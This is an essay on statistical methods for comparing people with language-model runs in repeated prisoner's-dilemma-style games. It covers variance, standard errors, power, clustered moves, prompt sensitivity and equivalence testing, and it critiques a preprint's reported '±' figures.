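People's results differ for two reasons. Some people are more cooperative or quicker than others, and the same person would play differently on another occasion. The variances (squared standard deviations) of these two sources add. If lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 27 points and chance variation in each person's play has one of 13, the total standard deviation is √(27² + 13²), or about 30 points.

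Runs of one model under one prompt differ only by chance. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that researchers can measure this variation directly in a model by repeating the prompt in fresh runs as often as they like, but not in people, who remember their earlier answers.

Extra runs are easy to add, but they only make the model's average more precise. Suppose people and runs both have a standard deviation of 30 points. With ten people and 20 runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 11.6 points. Unlimited runs would reduce it to 9.5 points, and so would recruiting ten more people and keeping the 20 runs.

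Whether 20 runs amount to 20 subjects or one depends on what a model is taken to represent. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes two main readings:

- *One subject, repeated.* The model is a single representative agent, and its varying replies are like one person's choices on different days. Twenty runs are then one subject playing 20 times.
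- *Draws from a population.* Each reply is like the choice of a different person picked at random. Twenty runs are then 20 subjects, and their spread should resemble the spread among people.

The evidence favours the first interpretation. Liang cites experiments by Mei and colleagues in which a model's replies varied far less than people's choices. People's choices also formed several clusters, which suggests different types of player, while the model's usually formed only one.

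Liang adds that a model could be a collection of identities, and that researchers bring these out by telling it who to play. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that assigning models an occupation changed their choices in economic games. But this variation depends on which identities the researchers pick, so it isn't an independent estimate of how much people vary.

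Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model is neither a single participant nor a population. Separate runs can be independent draws from one model's possible replies, but counting them as independent participants makes the sample look larger than it is. The average of 20 runs therefore estimates how one model plays under one prompt.

### Three readings of "±"

To judge a difference between two averages, researchers divide it by its standard error:

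ratio = difference / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages. In samples of this size, a ratio above about 2.1 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, meaning a gap this large would arise less than one time in 20 if there were no real difference.

If the model's averages come from 20 runs, as in the tournament, and the "±" on adaptation speed is a standard deviation, the two standard errors are 1.1 / √10 = 0.35 rounds and 0.6 / √20 = 0.13 rounds. The difference of 1.7 rounds is then 4.6 times its standard error of 0.37. If the "±" is already a standard error, the difference is only 1.4 times its standard error.

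The table gives the ratios for all three measures against the single-switch opponent.

| Meaning of "±" | Adaptation speed | Cooperation rate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard deviation** | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| **95% confidence interval** | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| **Standard error** | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The differences in speed, payoff and cooperation are all significant on the first reading. Only those in speed and payoff are significant on the middle reading, and none is on the last.

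The cooperation rates offer a way to test these readings. Suppose everyone had the same 62 per cent chance of cooperating in every round, independently of what had happened before. Over 25 rounds, chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 25) = 0.097

or 9.7 points. Real people also differ from one another, which should widen the spread further. The reported figure for people is 4.8 points, half of what chance alone would produce.

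A standard deviation that small is possible if play is very regular. For example, if everyone alternated between cooperating and defecting, their cooperation rates would be nearly the same. It is also possible if the games were much longer than the preprint states. One of its graphs covers 200 rounds. Over that many rounds, chance would account for 3.4 points, but differences between the ten people could add only about another 3.4.

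People usually differ far more than that. For example, Montero-Porras and colleagues found three groups of about equal size among people with fixed partners. If the mostly cooperative group cooperated 90 per cent of the time, the mixed group 55 per cent and the group stuck in mutual defection 20 per cent, the standard deviation would be about 29 percentage points.

The next table works backwards from the reported "±" on cooperation to the standard deviation that each reading implies.

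| Meaning of "±" | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard deviation** | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |
| **95% confidence interval** | 6.7 points | 9.4 points |
| **Standard error** | 15.2 points | 19.7 points |

Of the three readings of the "±" figures, only standard error gives people a spread wider than chance over 25 rounds. It is the most plausible reading, and under it the data can't distinguish people from the model on any measure. This isn't conclusive, because the same results include payoffs above the possible maximum, so the "±" figures could be wrong too.

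### What a narrower spread shows

The model's "±" figures are smaller than people's in every comparison, but if they are standard errors, they don't show that the model plays more consistently. Twenty runs produce a smaller standard error than ten people even when both vary equally. If these are standard errors, the model's cooperation varied more than people's, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points against 15.2.

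If the figures are standard deviations, the model's runs resembled one another more than the ten people did. But each person might be as consistent as the model. In the earlier example, people had a standard deviation of 30 points as a group, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 13. A model whose runs had a standard deviation of 13 points would vary as much as one person. To compare consistency, researchers would need each person to play the same opponent several times, and even then people would learn from one game to the next.

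A model's spread also depends on its settings. Of the 12 published experiments on models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used a temperature of 0, which nearly eliminates random variation, and five used 1. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can also change the average. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of cooperating in some situation at its normal temperature, it will cooperate every time at 0, which removes the spread but also raises the average.

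Nor does a narrow spread mean good play. A model that makes the same mistake in every run has no spread at all.

### What ten people can detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will produce a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. With ten people and 20 runs that vary equally, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is about

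2.8 × √(1/10 + 1/20) = 1.1 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the experiment can reliably detect a true gap in cooperation only if it is about 33 points or more. The reported gap is 4.5 points, or about one extra cooperative move in 25 rounds.

Detecting a gap that small requires far more players. The number needed in each group is

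2 × 2.8² × (30 / 4.5)² ≈ 700

With ten people and 20 runs, the chance of a significant result would be about 7 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent expected if there were no difference. Any significant result would also be misleading, because it would require an observed gap of at least 24 points, more than five times the true gap.

Differences in adaptation speed may be easier to detect. If the reported "±" values are standard errors, the standard deviations are about 3.5 rounds for people and 2.7 for the model. A little over 50 people and the same number of model runs would then be enough to detect a gap of 1.7 rounds.

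Researchers should base sample size calculations on pilot data from both people and models, because the number of people needed depends on how much people vary. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that models' replies often vary so little that a calculation based on them makes a small sample look sufficient.

### Rounds within a game

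Ten people who each play 25 rounds after a switch make 250 moves, but this doesn't make the sample 250. Someone who defected in round 12 is more likely than average to defect in round 13, so each extra move adds less information than a move by a new person. If m is the number of moves per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between moves by the same person, the effective number of moves is the total divided by

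1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 moves per person and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 8.2, so the 250 moves give about as much information as 30 independent ones. The standard error of people's cooperation rate is then 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 if researchers treat every move as independent.

Miller found an error of similar size in real tests of language models. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The problem can be much worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that counting every generated text separately in one of its measurements would exaggerate the sample size more than a hundredfold.

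The simplest remedy is to calculate one cooperation rate per person and one per run, then compare those rates. When two people play each other, the pair is the right unit because each player's moves affect the other's. The 92 people with fixed partners in Montero-Porras and colleagues' experiment therefore formed only 46 independent pairs.

Summarizing each game with one rate works less well when games end at random, because a rate from three rounds counts as much as one from 40. A mixed model can give longer games more weight. It separately estimates the differences between people and the chance variation within each person's play. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, recommends a version of this method for AI tests. The method often gives more precise results than simple averages,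 but it requires more assumptions about the data.

### Using the same people against every opponent

Each person in the preprint's study played all three opponents, so researchers can measure how each person's play changed. People cooperated 78.5 per cent of the time with the fixed-strategy opponent and 62.3 per cent with the single-switch one, a drop of 16.2 points. If different people had faced each opponent and the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error of this drop would be 13.4 points, and the drop would be 1.2 times its standard error.

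When the same ten people play both games, lasting differences between them cancel out. If people's rates in the two games have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 6 points and the ratio rises to 2.7, which is significant. The preprint gives only group averages, so readers can't calculate the correlation or the smaller standard error.

Researchers comparing people with the model can pair results by matching the games, since no run corresponds to a particular person. They could prepare 50 opponents, each with its own switch round and random numbers, and have one person and one run face each. If some opponents are harder to adapt to than others, that affects both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. When comparing the model's own results across opponents, its seventh run against one has no particular link to its seventh run against another unless both are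 part of one continuous chat.

Tests with written questions use this idea, since every model can answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models normally need to differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Matching games would probably help less, because two players' moves soon diverge even when they face identical programs.

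### One prompt and one model

A significant difference may also depend on the exact materials used. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates this with an old thought experiment about whether people do better at a task with nouns or with verbs. Two experimenters choose different sets of words, and one finds a significant advantage for nouns while the other finds one for verbs. Both tested enough people, but each treated a small selection of words as if it represented the whole language.

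Similarly, a prompt is one selection from many possible wordings. Lin's review cites tests in which trivial formatting changes shifted models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. More runs under one prompt can't reveal such effects. Suppose a model's average cooperation has a standard deviation of 15 points across equally reasonable wordings, and its runs under any one wording have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows two ways to estimate the model's average over all such wordings with 200 runs.

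| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One wording, 200 runs | 15.1 points |
| Ten wordings, 20 runs each | 4.9 points |

With a single wording, the usual calculation would give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is correct for this exact prompt but about ten times too small for reasonable prompts in general. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work by Keller and colleagues, similarly distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider range they represent. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range.

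The same applies to the choice of model. With fewer than five models, Lin recommends only describing how those models behaved, without generalising to others. Even a larger set may contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models aren't independent of one another, and Wang suggests that they behave alike because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Singh and colleagues report on one unnamed model, so a clear result would apply only to that model.

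### Averages that hide slow players

Adaptation times are usually skewed because they cannot fall below zero, but a few players may take many rounds. Suppose ten people adapt after 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 12 and 12 rounds. Their average is 5.4 rounds with a standard error of 1.1, which matches the preprint if its "±" is a standard error. But the median is 4 rounds, and without the two slowest people the average is 3.75, almost the same as the model's 3.7.

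These invented times show that two people who misunderstood the game or were slow to give up on cooperation could produce a gap of 1.7 rounds, even if people aren't generally slower. With so few people, researchers can publish every individual time in less space than a graph takes.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests tests that don't assume a bell-shaped distribution. One is the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the results together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Another is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data to see how much the difference varies. Neither makes up for a small sample, and Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like standard intervals, were too narrow in small samples.

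### Comparing whole distributions

People and a model can have the same average cooperation rate even if no individual person behaves like the model. Suppose five people cooperate 30 per cent of the time and another five cooperate 95 per cent of the time, while the model cooperates 62.5 per cent of the time in every run. Both averages are 62.5 per cent, but none of the people cooperates at close to that rate.

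Two common measures capture this difference:

- The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* compares the share of each group at or below every possible value and takes the largest gap. At a cooperation rate of 50 per cent, for example, half the people fall below that level but none of the runs do, so the gap is 0.5. No other value gives a larger one.
- The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far results have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Here every person's rate has to move by 32.5 points.

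These comparisons need large samples too. With ten people and 20 runs, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.5 is only borderline significant, even though the two groups in this example don't overlap at all.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used both measures to compare people with 360 combinations of model settings. In one game, four players repeatedly decided how much to put into a shared pot. Raising the temperature widened the spread of the models' first contributions, so the right settings could partly reproduce the variety among people in round 1. But people gave less as the game went on, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

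A measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. Mei and colleagues counted a model's replies as human-like if they were likely choices for a person. Liang notes that a model would score best on this measure by always making the most common human choice, so its replies would show none of the variation found among people.

### Testing several outcomes

The preprint compares people and the model on three measures against two opponents. If there were no real differences and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent.

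A common remedy is the Holm procedure, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference) and relaxes it for each larger one. With three tests, the smallest p-value must be below 1.7 per cent, the next below 2.5 per cent and the last below 5 per cent. Testing stops at the first failure. If the preprint's "±" is a 95 per cent interval, the payoff difference has a p-value of about 3.4 per cent, which is significant on its own but not after this correction.

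Researchers who compare many prompts and models are more likely to get false positives because they run more tests. Wang and colleagues ran 112 tests of whether assigned identities made models' choices more or less consistent. At the usual 0.05 threshold, they could expect five or six false positives. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no effect. Lin recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons before collecting data and labelling the rest as exploratory.

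Adaptation speed, cooperation and payoff are measured in the same games, so one unusual player can shift all three. Significant results on all three would therefore not be three separate confirmations.

### No significant difference is not equality

If the "±" figures are standard errors, the difference in cooperation is far from significant. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from 9 points less cooperation by the model to 18 points more, so the data are compatible with equal cooperation and with a large gap in either direction.

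To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each end of the margin. In the preprint, the interval would run from about −7 to +16 points, so with a margin of 10 points the result would show neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

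In a very large experiment, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the gap is 2 points with a standard error of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant. But the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3 points, well within an equivalence margin of 5 points.

Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could choose one wide enough to include the result. They can use the game's payoffs to set it. Against constant defection, a player loses 1 point with each cooperative move, so a player who cooperates 5 percentage points more often over 25 rounds loses an extra 1.25 points. If that is too little to matter, 5 percentage points is a reasonable margin, but it requires a large experiment. With a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and no true difference, researchers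 would need about 620 people and 620 model runs for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence. With a margin of 10 percentage points, they would need about 155 of each.
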